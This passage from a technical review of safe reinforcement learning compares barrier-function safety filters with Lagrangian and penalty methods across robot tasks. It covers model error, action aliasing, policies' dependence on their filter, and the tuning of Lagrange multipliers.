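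- They kept the bad model and recalculated the margin on the new policy's own episodes. Coverage recovered, but the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13, so large that the motors could barely satisfy the altitude conditions.
- They fitted a new model to the new policy's own data, and coverage on held-out episodes was 0.96.

A larger margin is therefore a poor substitute for a correct model. The table shows median coverage across trained policies before and after the repair, and the worst policy's coverage after it.

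| Task | Median, weak excitation | Median, strong excitation | Worst policy, strong excitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D quadrotor, hold position | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| 2D quadrotor, track path | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| 3D quadrotor, hold position | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 3D quadrotor, track path | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Walker | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.02 |

The quadrotor medians came close to the 0.95 target and stayed between 0.88 and 0.99 when Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron repeated the procedure with new data. The running robots improved but remained far below the target, probably because the model's features can't represent the sudden forces when a foot hits the ground. The low minimums come from policies that push the motors to their limits.

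Stronger noise has its own risks. In one episode, the quadrotor spun far enough for its yaw angle to wrap around, which appeared in the data as a jump of 6.15 radians in a single step. This one point distorted the whole fit until the researchers treated angles as circular.

Poor coverage doesn't always lead to violations, because the margin matters only when the robot is close to violating a barrier condition. With the filter, the quadrotors were this close on at most 3% of steps, compared with 69% for Walker and 99% for HalfCheetah. A running robot gets more reward for going faster, so it spends most of its time near the speed limit, where a prediction error can cause a violation.

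### The price of a larger margin

For the running robots, Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron let the margin ρ adapt during training:

ρ ← ρ + γ(0.95 − covered),

where "covered" is 1 if the latest error was within the margin and 0 if it wasn't, and γ is a small step size. Each miss raises the margin by 0.95γ and each hit lowers it by 0.05γ, so it settles where about 95% of errors fall inside. After training, the margin stays at its last value.

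| Robot and margin | Return | Violating steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, adaptive | 2,540 | 2.4 |
| Walker, fixed | 3,095 | 31.9 |
| HalfCheetah, adaptive | 2,710 | 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah, fixed | 3,219 | 72.3 |

With a fixed margin, the filter helped little on HalfCheetah. The adaptive margin solved most of the problem but reduced return by 16% to 18%. Some of the lost reward had been earned by breaking the speed limit.

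Even with the adaptive margin, about 80% of episodes on Walker and 28% on HalfCheetah were unsafe, too many to pass the certification test. Margins large enough to pass brought both figures down to 0.1% but reduced return by 88% on Walker and 31% on HalfCheetah, largely because the robots moved more slowly. On the quadrotors and CartPole, policies trained with the filter passed without a margin and lost no return.

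The fixed penalty reached zero violating steps on both running robots without using a model, with returns of 2,697 and 2,751. Where the model was poor, this cost-based method combined safety and return much better than the filter did.

### Changing the robot after training

A policy trained on costs has no explicit model, but it is still adapted to the robot it trained on. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron altered the simulation after training and tested each method without retraining any policy or refitting any filter. They delayed each action by one step, added a constant bias of 0.05 to the actions, pulled the quadrotor down with a force equal to 3% of its weight, or made it 5% heavier or lighter. The table gives the percentage of episodes that violated a protected constraint.

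| Task | Method | Delay | Bias | Force | 5% heavier | 5% lighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, track path | Filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 2D, track path | Penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 2D, track path | Multiplier | 0 | 1 | 2 | 37 | 2 |
| 3D, hold position | Filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 26 |
| 3D, hold position | Penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 65 | 0 |
| 3D, hold position | Multiplier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
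| 3D, track path | Filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 3D, track path | Penalty | 0 | 0 | 16 | 73 | 0 |
| 3D, track path | Multiplier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The methods differed little under delay and bias. The filter did better than the penalty under the downward force on 3D path tracking, but worse than both cost-based methods when the quadrotor was lighter and had to hold its position. All the methods mostly failed when the 3D quadrotor carried extra weight, although the penalty-trained policies survived in about a third of episodes.

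The 3D quadrotor's thrust can vary by only 10% above or below what it needs to hover. A quadrotor that is 5% heavier uses half of that reserve to stay in the air. This leaves it with only about half the upward acceleration, so a filter designed for the full reserve starts to brake a descent too late.

Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron tested whether errors in the Koopman model caused the filter's failures by replacing the model with the simulator's own equations for the unaltered robot. One-step prediction errors fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000, but most results barely changed. The heavier 3D quadrotor still violated its altitude limit in every episode. On CartPole, a one-step delay still made 93% of episodes unsafe in one task and 100% in the other, and the cost-based methods did about as badly (77% to 100%). The only clear change was for the lighter quadrotor holding its position, where unsafe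 episodes fell from 26% to 4%.

They conclude that the perturbations and limited thrust, not the learned model, caused the failures. The test rules out errors in fitting the model as the main cause. But the replacement equations still assumed the original mass, so the test doesn't show how a filter using the new mass would have performed.

Another of their experiments suggests that the 3D quadrotor had enough thrust to avoid most of these failures if the filter intervened earlier. They certified the filtered policies on a random mixture of normal and altered episodes, which led to margins two to eight times the calibrated size. With these margins, the share of unsafe episodes with the heavier quadrotor fell from 100% to between 0% and 16%. Return across the mixture rose slightly, from 184 to 188, because fewer episodes failed. On CartPole, no margin could compensate for the delay.

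Filters have done better in other tests of model error, but those tests lack a cost-based baseline. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) lowers the friction from the assumed value of 1.0 to 0.85 and then 0.70. Across 16 obstacle layouts, the planner without a filter was unsafe on 3 at a friction of 0.85 and on 7 at 0.70. With the filter, it was unsafe on 0 and 1, respectively. The filter needed slack about ten times as often as at normal friction, though still on fewer than 2% of steps. The planner also assumed a friction of 1.0, so it was a weaker baseline than a policy trained to avoid violations.

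*V-OCBF* (2025) reports that a filter learned from recorded data suffers only a mild loss of safety when random noise of up to 20% of the action range disturbs a ground vehicle's actions. This is a weaker test than an error in the model would be, because random noise averages out over time, while a wrong mass or a motor effect with the wrong sign pushes the robot in the same direction at every step.

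### Point Run 0: when one step is not enough

Even an accurate model doesn't help if the filter can't plan far enough ahead. On Point Run 0, the Koopman margins covered at least 97% of prediction errors, including on policies quite unlike the one that collected the data. The filtered SAC agent was still unsafe more often than the Lagrangian agent.

The robot has to turn before it can push away from a wall, and turning alone doesn't change its sideways speed. A filter that evaluates one step at a time therefore gives the turn no credit and starts it too late for the push to keep the robot safe. A policy trained on costs can learn the whole manoeuvre, because the violation at the end lowers the value of the actions that led to it.

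Before training, Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron checked for this kind of problem by calculating an authority ratio. This is the largest change that the actions can make to the predicted barrier value in one step, measured from the middle of the action range, divided by the margin. A ratio below 2 is a warning that the margin uses up much of what the motors can do. The median was 0.91 on Point Run 0 and 1.38 on Point Circle 2, where the filter worked perfectly, so the check ranked the two tasks correctly but gave a warning for both. Increasing the margin on Point Run 0 made the problem worse because the motors already couldn't do what the smaller margin required, and none of the filtered SAC policies passed certification at any margin.

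Some filters look further ahead. The filter in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) accepts a proposed action only if a backup controller could then return the system to a known safe region within a fixed number of steps. A Gaussian process learns the dynamics during training, which reduces the knowledge needed in advance, and the paper reports no violations on a set of control tasks. But somebody has to supply the backup controller and a region that the system is certain never to leave under that controller, which requires additional knowledge of the dynamics.

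### Filters learned from experience

If a filter could learn everything it needs, cost-based methods would lose their main practical advantage. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) presents a filter that partly meets this condition. The method fits several neural networks to data from the environment and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the model is unreliable. The filter trains entirely inside this learned model, where failures do no harm, and has to avoid both failures and regions where the model is unreliable. As the robot collects more data, the reliable region grows and the filter becomes less strict.

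Eisele and colleagues report that their method had about a hundredth as many failures during training as established safe reinforcement learning methods on a cart-and-pole task and a two-legged walker, with equal or better performance. The walker result suggests that the Koopman filter struggled with legged robots because of the type of model it uses, and that learned models in general can handle them. The method needs some initial data from the environment, and it is safe on the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate.

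Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, dispense with the model altogether. They train a network Q(s, a) to estimate the worst harm that will occur if the robot takes action a in state s and then behaves as safely as possible. Harm here is a signed quantity, such as how far a limb reaches into a forbidden area, and a negative value means the robot is clear of it. A second network, the filter, learns to change the proposed action a into an executed action a* that minimizes

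‖a* − a‖² + λ·max(Q(s, a*) + δ, 0),

where δ is a margin and λ a weight. When a safe action exists, a large λ makes the filter choose one near the proposal. When none exists, the filter picks an action with low predicted harm.

The baselines included a Lagrangian method with a multiplier for each state, a method that alternates between improving reward and reducing harm, PPO with a fixed penalty, and a barrier filter built on a simplified model that ignores limits on acceleration. All of them used the same signed harm function, which is more informative than a 0/1 cost. On Safety Gym's Car-Circle task, FAITH was safe in every test episode, with a mean return of 19.2, while every baseline had violations. On a simpler task, in which a point must stay between two boundaries while its reward pulls it outwards, the Lagrangian method's results varied widely between seeds.

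That simple task also shows how much a model helps, because its exact solution is known. PPO with an exact barrier function scored −219.4, practically the optimum and slightly better than the −220.6 that FAITH scored without any model. PPO with the simplified barrier, a bad model, did worse than FAITH. It scored −241.4 at its more cautious setting and was never safe at a less cautious one.

In the largest experiment, a simulated humanoid with 29 joints had to walk without entering protected areas. In a harder version, it had to do this after being pushed. The table shows the percentage of safe episodes and the return. A higher gain in the barrier filter lets the robot approach the protected area faster.

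| Method | Walking: safe (%) | Walking: return | Push: safe (%) | Push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37 | 2,428 | 21.53 | 123 |
| Simplified barrier, gain 0 | 99.95 | 2,094 | 84.52 | 116 |
| Simplified barrier, gain 0.1 | 99.95 | 2,182 | 83.35 | 116 |
| Simplified barrier, gain 1 | 99.71 | 2,362 | 78.56 | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95 | 2,365 | 85.45 | 80 |

On the walking task, FAITH had the best safety rate and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. On the push task, it led the most cautious barrier filter by about 38 episodes out of 4,096, which could be chance. Its return was 31% lower because the robot would fall over rather than enter the protected area. Zhang, Singh and colleagues left Lagrangian and penalty methods out of the table because these methods performed poorly on the humanoid, but gave no figures.

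Learning a filter from experience also sacrifices safety during training, which is the main reason for using one. FAITH's network needs examples of unsafe states to learn how to avoid them, and its training procedure stores and reuses those states by design. The published safety rates cover only finished policies. The weight λ also requires some of the tuning that filters are supposed to avoid. When the maximum weight was cut to a quarter of the chosen value, the safety rate fell to 95% on Car-Circle and from 100% to almost zero on the simple task.

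*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the mathematical form of a predictive safety filter but learns its coefficients by trial and error. A predictive safety filter uses a model to plan several steps ahead and makes the smallest change to the current action that keeps the whole plan safe. The paper compares the learned filter with the model-based original and with an ordinary neural network trained as a filter. In each test, a standard controller with added noise proposes the actions.

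On the cart and pole, the learned filter had no violations at any noise level. At the highest level, the ordinary network violated a constraint on 9.6% of steps when balancing and 0.7% when following a path. The model-based filter stopped working at that level because it couldn't find a safe plan. At the second-highest level, it had no violations when balancing but violated constraints on 68% of steps when following a path. Its model was a linear approximation of a nonlinear system, so a better model might have helped. However, the filter also stopped working under heavy noise on a linear system. A slack variable like the one in Cheng and colleagues' filter would have let it continue with the least bad action.

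Yin and colleagues did not test a cost-based method, and they measured how much each filter changed the proposed actions rather than measuring the return. Their filter also learns from a penalty on violations, so it has to commit some violations during training. "Verifiable" in the title refers to a mathematical test of the trained filter. If the filter passes, no proposed action can take the system out of a given safe set. The test applies only to linear systems and requires their exact equations.

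## Whether learning through a filter helps or harms the policy

Most of the comparisons so far tested the filtered agent with its filter still running and the Lagrangian agent on its own. The policy and filter together therefore achieved the zero violations reported for filtered agents. This is the right measure if the filter will stay on the robot. But an engineer may want to remove the filter after training because it is slow or needs a simulator that the real robot doesn't have, and then only the policy's own behaviour matters. A filtered agent never experiences the consequences of the unsafe actions it proposes, so it may not learn to avoid them.

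The filter may also change how well the agent learns its task. The theorem that a perfect filter does not reduce return is about the best policy available in the filtered environment, which a learning algorithm can fail to find.

### Docking a spacecraft with the filter on and off

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents, partly to find out whether agents come to depend on a filter. They used PPO, which learns only from data its latest policy collected, and SAC. They trained each combination of settings with ten random seeds, then tested each finished policy for 100 episodes, both with the filter on and with it off.

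One task was the pendulum of Cheng and colleagues. In the others, set in either two or three dimensions, a spacecraft started 100 to 150 m from a second spacecraft and had to come within 20 m of it at no more than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforced a speed limit that became stricter as the distance shrank.

The filters differed in how they replaced a rejected action and how they defined the safe set. A backup filter hands control to a fixed, cautious controller, while a nearest-action filter, which is an ordinary barrier filter, substitutes the closest safe action. The safe set is defined either by a formula written in advance or by a simulation that checks whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe.

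Hamilton and colleagues compared five ways of training:

- no filter and no penalty;
- no filter, with a fixed penalty for violations;
- a filter and no penalty;
- a filter, with a penalty whenever it corrects an action;
- a filter, with the executed action stored in the training data in place of the proposed one.

On the pendulum, PPO agents trained with a filter and the usual data earned about 988 of a possible 1,000 points whether the filter was on or off. This fits Cheng and colleagues' observation that the corrections had stopped by the end of training.

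Docking gave different results. The table shows the share of test episodes in which the PPO agents docked successfully, and the average number of violating steps per episode with the filter off.

| Task and filter | No penalty: docked, filter on (%) | No penalty: docked, filter off (%) | No penalty: violating steps, filter off | Penalty: docked, filter on (%) | Penalty: docked, filter off (%) | Penalty: violating steps, filter off |
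|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, backup, formula | 85 | 83 | 155 | 88 | 89 | 1.2 |
| 2D, backup, simulation | 92 | 34 | 148 | 73 | 46 | 148 |
| 2D, nearest action, formula | 96 | 23 | 127 | 93 | 80 | 153 |
| 2D, nearest action, simulation | 96 | 19 | 115 | 95 | 77 | 156 |
| 3D, backup, formula | 60 | 55 | 134 | 94 | 93 | 1.0 |
| 3D, backup, simulation | 50 | 44 | 152 | 89 | 92 | 1.2 |
| 3D, nearest action, formula | 68 | 54 | 133 | 89 | 89 | 6.0 |

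The table omits the fourth 3D filter, which intervened on almost every step. Agents trained with a penalty and no filter docked in 80% of episodes when run without a filter but in only 3% when run with this one, so the filter itself was preventing docking.

Agents trained with the 2D simulation-based backup filter and no penalty show the clearest dependence. They docked in 92% of episodes when the filter was on and 34% when it was off. With it off, they also violated a constraint on 148 of the 176 steps in an average episode. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter, and that which ones do depends on the random seed.

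They recommend the formula-based backup filter because agents trained with it docked about as often after it was switched off. But the test returns suggest that switching it off may have made little difference because it had protected the agents so poorly. The test return included a penalty of at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit, even for agents trained without penalties. In 2D, those agents scored −22.5 with this filter on. Docking, crashing and approaching the target can change the return by only a few points, so the agents must have been speeding despite the filter.

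The penalty on corrections helped in most cases, but it was small. Each corrected step reduced the reward by 0.001, so 100 corrections removed a tenth of the reward for docking. Agents trained with the 2D nearest-action filters relied on corrections despite the penalty. Without the filter, they still docked in more than three quarters of episodes but violated a constraint on about 40% of steps. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of a larger penalty to future work.

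Agents trained with a fixed penalty and no filter were consistently among the best when tested without a filter. They docked in 68% to 93% of 2D episodes and 79% to 89% of 3D episodes, with about one violating step per episode. These ranges come from four repetitions of the same unfiltered training, so a 20-point difference between two filters may be due to chance. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a good reward function matters more than safe exploration. Their conclusion applies to the finished policy, not to violations during training.

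PPO performed very badly when it stored the executed action, docking in at most 3% of episodes. On the pendulum, it earned 851 points with the filter and 307 without it. PPO's update assumes that its own policy chose the actions in its data, but the filter had chosen many of them.

SAC docked in at most about one episode in nine under any setting, so its docking results are little help in judging whether the policy comes to depend on the filter. The designers had chosen the reward values with PPO in mind.

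### Replacing, projecting and masking unsafe actions

Hamilton and colleagues' mixed results depend partly on filters that failed to hold the constraint. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by computing a set of safe states in advance. From every state in the set, at least one action keeps the system inside it, whatever disturbance occurs within known bounds. They then used this set to compare three ways of keeping an agent's actions safe:

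- Replacement swaps an unsafe proposal for another safe action, either a random one or the output of a fallback controller.
- Projection executes the nearest safe action, like the barrier filters described earlier.
- Masking lets the agent choose only among safe actions.

When the policy chooses from a short list of actions, masking removes the unsafe ones. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the range of proposals to fit the safe range. If proposals run from −1 to 1 and the safe range is −0.4 to 0.4, a proposal of 0.5 becomes 0.2. Their version requires the safe range to be a box with the same centre as the full range, so it can exclude many safe actions.

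The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to hold a 2D quadrotor in position despite random disturbances. Krasowski and colleagues ran TD3, SAC, the discrete-action algorithm DQN, and continuous and discrete versions of PPO, with ten seeds each. For replacement and projection, they also varied whether the learner received the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty for each correction, the executed action, or both the penalized proposed action and the executed action.

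Projection, masking and replacement all prevented every violation during training, while the unfiltered algorithms still had some on the quadrotor after they had converged. Averaged over the five algorithms, replacement with random safe actions earned more reward on the quadrotor than projection or masking and intervened less often. Projection did much worse than replacement when the learner received only the proposed action.

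Penalizing corrections gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. Filtered agents trained with this penalty outperformed the average unfiltered agent. Learning from executed actions helped projection on average but hurt replacement, which changes actions more. It also worked poorly with PPO, as in Hamilton and colleagues' experiments. On the pendulum, discrete PPO with projection ended with an average reward of −0.52 when it learned from executed actions, and the filter was still correcting 28% of steps. With a penalty instead, the reward was −0.14 and the filter made almost no corrections.

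This is good evidence that a valid filter doesn't have to reduce performance, and that how the learner treats corrections matters a great deal. It is weaker evidence for choosing between filters and multipliers, because the comparison included no cost-based method, and a low intervention rate with the filter on is only indirect evidence that a policy would be safe without it.

Krasowski and colleagues suggest that projection performs worse because it moves unsafe proposals to the edge of the safe range. The agent then often has few safe actions in the next state, and even fewer after several unsafe proposals in a row. Projection also makes it hard for the agent to tell one unsafe proposal from another.

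### Action aliasing

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this second problem action aliasing. The filter maps many proposed actions to the same executed action, so they lead to the same next state and reward.

This matters because of how many algorithms improve a policy. They train a second network, the critic, to estimate q(x, u), the return that the agent can expect after proposing action u in state x. They then adjust the policy towards actions with a higher estimate. For a policy that always proposes the same action in a given state, the gradient is the average of

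(change in the proposed action per change in the policy's parameters) × (change in q per change in the proposed action).

If F(x, u) is the executed action, any two proposals u that the filter maps to the same action in state x have the same true value of q. An accurate critic therefore has zero gradient with respect to u across these proposals, so the policy gets no indication of which way to move.

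In the cart example, the filter executed −0.48 m/s² when the policy proposed +1, and it would have done the same for a proposal of 0. If braking at −1 m/s² would earn more in the long run, training could reveal this only if the policy proposed something below −0.48. Near +1, a slightly lower proposal leads to the same executed action, so the critic provides no signal to lower the proposal.

When actions have several components, the policy loses only part of its gradient. It can still learn to move along the boundary of the safe actions, but gets no signal to move straight towards it. The policy loses more of the gradient at a corner where two constraints meet. Markgraf and colleagues show this effect in one state of a quadrotor task where the best action is safe. Without a filter, 50 policy updates brought the proposed action to the best one, but with a filter the proposed actions never entered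 the safe range, and the executed actions weren't the best ones either.

A designer can instead make the filter the last layer of the policy network and calculate how the executed action responds to the proposed one. The problem remains, because the cart's executed action is min(u, −0.48), whose derivative is zero for any proposal above −0.48. A slightly wrong critic may still have a useful slope when the filter is in the environment, but when the filter is in the policy, this derivative is zero whatever the critic learns. Consistent with this, aliasing did more harm in Markgraf and colleagues' experiments when the filter was part of the policy, though with suitable corrections this design matched or beat the other in a range of environments. They also prove that the two designs produce identical updates for one common group of algorithms, which use stochastic policies and a critic that values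 only states.

Replacement also causes aliasing, since every unsafe proposal has the same range of outcomes. It may do less damage than projection because a random or very cautious action is often worse than a good safe one, so a policy that tries both can learn to prefer safe proposals. Projection returns the closest safe action, so an unsafe proposal may not reduce the agent's reward. The continuous masking method avoids aliasing as long as more than one action is safe, because each proposal leads to a different executed action.

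### Stalled training and the penalty on corrections

Action aliasing can stop learning completely. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron found that 4 of 10 runs of their filtered SAC agent on CartPole never learned the task. Those runs ended with returns between 8 and 32, while the others reached about 136. In one of the failed runs, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action. The critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a run that learned the task.

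They repaired the problem by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

r − w‖(u − F(x, u))/Δ‖²,

where Δ is half the width of the action range and w is a weight. The penalty grows with the size of the correction, so it restores a slope in the flat region. If the cart's acceleration can range from −2 to +2, Δ is 2. With w = 0.3, a proposal of +1 costs 0.16 and a proposal of 0 costs 0.02. The policy now has a reason to lower its proposal, even though the filter executes −0.48 in both cases.

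With w = 0.3, all four stalled runs recovered, with returns between 134 and 137 and no violations. The healthy runs were unaffected. With w = 1, one run recovered only partially, so the weight has to be chosen carefully.

In principle, this penalty doesn't reduce the best return an agent can achieve. For any policy that relies on the filter, there is another that proposes exactly what the filter would have executed. It earns the same reward and needs no corrections, so it incurs no penalty. In practice, a policy that explores by adding random noise to its actions will sometimes cross the boundary and be penalized, which may encourage it to stay further away than necessary.

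A constant penalty for every correction makes safe proposals more attractive than unsafe ones, but it doesn't distinguish a proposal just outside the safe range from one far outside it. Krasowski and colleagues still found that a constant penalty improved training, probably because their agents tried enough actions on both sides of the boundary.

Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron also tried training the critic on executed actions. One of ten CartPole runs still stalled, even with the penalty, and its final policy violated a protected constraint in 92% of episodes. The policy relies on the critic's estimates for proposed actions, but the critic is trained only on executed ones, so those estimates are extrapolations whenever the filter intervenes. The method also made training about six times slower, because the filter had to solve an extra problem for every training example.

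Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron take the form of the penalty from *Safety Filtering While Training* (2025), in which Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig introduced it to stop agents from relying on the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that training with the filter and this penalty improved return and learning speed on quadrotors, in simulation and on real hardware. Markgraf and colleagues cite similar penalties from as early as 2021, and say that penalties proportional to the correction often work better than constant ones or none, and that the hardware experiments confirmed this.

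### The same policies without their filter

If the penalty on corrections stops agents from relying on the filter, their policies should be safe without it. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron tested this by switching the filter off after training. The table shows the percentage of episodes that violated a protected constraint, averaged over five policies per task. The first two columns of figures are for policies trained with both the filter and the penalty.

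| Task | Trained with filter, filter on | Trained with filter, filter off | Multiplier, no filter | Plain SAC, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, hold position | 0 | 29.5 | 3.6 | 32.4 |
| CartPole, track path | 0 | 15.3 | 9.6 | 58.0 |
| 2D quadrotor, hold position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2D quadrotor, track path | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 39.2 |
| 3D quadrotor, hold position | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.8 |
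| 3D quadrotor, track path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

On the quadrotors, the policies were nearly safe without the filter, and even the worst policy was unsafe in only 4% of episodes. However, only 2D path tracking is a demanding test, because plain SAC seldom violated a protected constraint on the other three tasks. In 2D path tracking, training with the filter and the penalty reduced unsafe episodes from 39.2% to 2.1%, so the policy had learned most of what the filter enforced.

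On CartPole, when the task was to hold a position, the policy trained with a safety filter was about as unsafe without it as plain SAC, which had never had any protection. The filtered agent is safer than the Lagrangian one while its filter is on, but it is eight times as likely to have an unsafe episode when both policies run alone.

When the CartPole agent was holding a position, the filter changed its action on only 1.8% of steps. Yet one episode in three or four was unsafe without the filter, compared with none when it was on. A low correction rate is therefore weak evidence that a policy no longer needs its filter.

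The running robots did even worse. Without the filter, 80% of the walker's episodes and 84% of HalfCheetah's were unsafe. Turning the filter on with the margin used in training lowered HalfCheetah's figure but left the walker's unchanged.

PPO agents trained with the filter learned less about safety than the SAC agents. When the filter was removed, they were unsafe in 37% of episodes on 2D path tracking and 24% when holding a position in 3D, compared with 40% and 10% for PPO agents trained without one. This may be because their reward didn't penalize the filter's corrections. The algorithm may also matter, since Hamilton and colleagues saw dependence on the filter more often with PPO than with SAC.

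A policy's dependence on its filter is not in itself a defect if the robot will keep the filter, so the relevant comparison is between training with the filter and adding it afterwards. On CartPole, the two approaches gave similar results. Plain SAC policies that received the filter only after training all passed the certification test, with an average return of 133, compared with 134 and 135 for policies trained with it. On the quadrotors, all 20 filter-trained policies passed, compared with 15 of 20 plain policies with the filter added later. On these tasks, training with the filter mainly reduced violations during learning rather than improving the final policy.

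### Training a policy to run without the filter

Some methods use the filter only during training and aim from the start for a policy that is safe without it. One of them, *Learn With Imagination*, assigns a cost to the violation that a blocked action would have caused. This imagined cost measures the danger directly, and the learner can hold it to a limit as it would a real cost. A penalty on the size of corrections is a poorer measure of danger, because a small correction may prevent a more serious violation than a large one does.

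Yang and colleagues have the same aim in *CBF-RL* (2025). They filter the agent's actions with a barrier function during training and add a barrier term to the reward, so that the policy learns the constraint instead of relying on the filter to enforce it.

Both methods address a problem shown in Hamilton and colleagues' results, which is that an agent has little reason to stop proposing unsafe actions if it isn't penalized for them. Neither method can guarantee that the trained policy is safe without the filter. A fair comparison with a Lagrangian method therefore has to test both policies without a filter, and the filter's remaining advantage is that it prevented violations during training.

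## How well the Lagrangian baselines are tuned

A filter can also win a comparison because the researchers gave the Lagrangian method poor settings. Besides the budget, they must choose the multiplier's starting value, its learning rate, the rule that updates it and the length of training. A multiplier that starts low and rises slowly lets the agent violate the constraint for much of a short training run. One that starts too high can make the agent so cautious that it stops attempting the task.

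Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*. The official code of MAPPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO-Lagrangian for teams of robots, updates the multiplier with a step size of 10^-7. The excess cost must add up to ten million before the multiplier rises by 1, so the multiplier hardly moves from its starting value. A Lagrangian method with a step size of zero is just a fixed penalty, as *Position* (2025) points out.

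Zhang, So and colleagues therefore ran the method with two starting values on eight simulated tasks. With a starting value of 1, the robots generally did the task well but often broke the constraint. With 5, they were safer but did the task badly. In one task, three robots had to pass through a corridor and cover three goals. They left one robot behind with the lower value and ignored the goals altogether with the higher one. A third version used a step size of 0.003, the smallest at which the method didn't ignore the constraint. Its training was unstable, and it did worst on the six tasks that used a simple particle simulator. Testing only one of these versions would have made Lagrangian methods look unsafe, overcautious or unstable, depending on which one was chosen.

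### Oscillation and PID control

The usual update rule tends to make cost oscillate. The multiplier λ rises as long as cost is above the budget, so it peaks when cost returns to the budget. By then λ is too high, and cost falls well below the budget before λ comes down. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows a run with the four-legged Doggo in which cost and λ oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

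Control engineers know this behaviour from integral control, in which a controller reacts only to the accumulated error. The standard remedy is PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term. For a multiplier the rule becomes

λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·I + K_D·D).

Here e = J_C − d is the current excess over the budget, I is the running total of e (never below zero), and D is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if cost fell. The K's are constants that the experimenter must choose. The proportional term raises λ as soon as cost exceeds the budget and lowers it as soon as cost starts to fall. The derivative term responds to rising cost even before cost reaches the budget. On the Doggo task, these changes damped the swings and greatly reduced violations.

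The *Case Study* in the documentation of OmniSafe, a widely used software library, gives a similar account. PPO-Lagrangian's costs fluctuated strongly on four tasks, which the case study attributes to the difficulty of choosing the Lagrange multiplier's starting value and learning rate. A PID version markedly reduced the largest violations. The plots leave out points more than three standard deviations from the mean, so the worst violations may be missing.

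PID control of the Lagrange multiplier doesn't always help. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between a PID multiplier and an ordinary one, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a car drives to goals, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID, 16.7 with the ordinary multiplier and 19.9 for an unconstrained agent. But 1% of episodes had a cost above 83 with PID, and above 64 with the ordinary multiplier.

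### Measuring the best fixed multiplier

Judging an automatic multiplier update requires knowing how a well-chosen fixed multiplier would have performed. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimated this for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, a point robot drives in circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four, a one-legged hopper, a walker, HalfCheetah and an ant run under a speed limit. For each task they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten seeds and 35 million steps per run. Plotting return against cost for all 25 multipliers gives a curve that shows roughly how much return is available at each cost.

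Spoor and colleagues rescaled the policy updates so that reward and cost have equal influence on every task when the multiplier λ is 1. Even so, the multiplier that met a cost limit of 25 ranged from 0.73 for pushing to 4.33 for pressing buttons. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 tripled the multiplier needed for pushing but raised it by only a third for circling. A multiplier tuned for one task or cost limit may therefore be a poor choice for another.

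The shape of the return-cost curve also differs between tasks. On the circling task, return falls steeply as cost drops below about 20, but allowing more cost above 20 raises return only a little. On the button task, the slope is almost constant. The hopper's curve is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again beyond that.

Spoor and colleagues then compared three ways of setting the multiplier: the fixed value at which the smoothed cost curve crossed the limit, the ordinary update (starting at 1 with a step size of 0.035), and a PID update. The cost limits were 10 and 25 for the navigation tasks and 25 and 400 for the running tasks. The table gives the averages for the running tasks over the last 5% of training.

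| Robot and cost limit | Fixed: return | Fixed: cost | Ordinary: return | Ordinary: cost | PID: return | PID: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 | 6.3 | 1,683 | 24.5 | 1,444 | 26.6 |
| Walker, 25 | 2,669 | 3.0 | 3,128 | 22.6 | 3,132 | 29.8 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | 2,862 | 4.8 | 2,746 | 22.3 | 2,965 | 16.8 |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602 | 0.5 | 3,387 | 27.8 | 3,332 | 18.6 |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980 | 429 | 1,683 | 358 | 1,713 | 347 |
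| Walker, 400 | 4,334 | 410 | 3,400 | 382 | 4,089 | 418 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089 | 284 | 2,940 | 315 | 3,366 | 387 |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023 | 506 | 2,727 | 323 | 2,204 | 377 |

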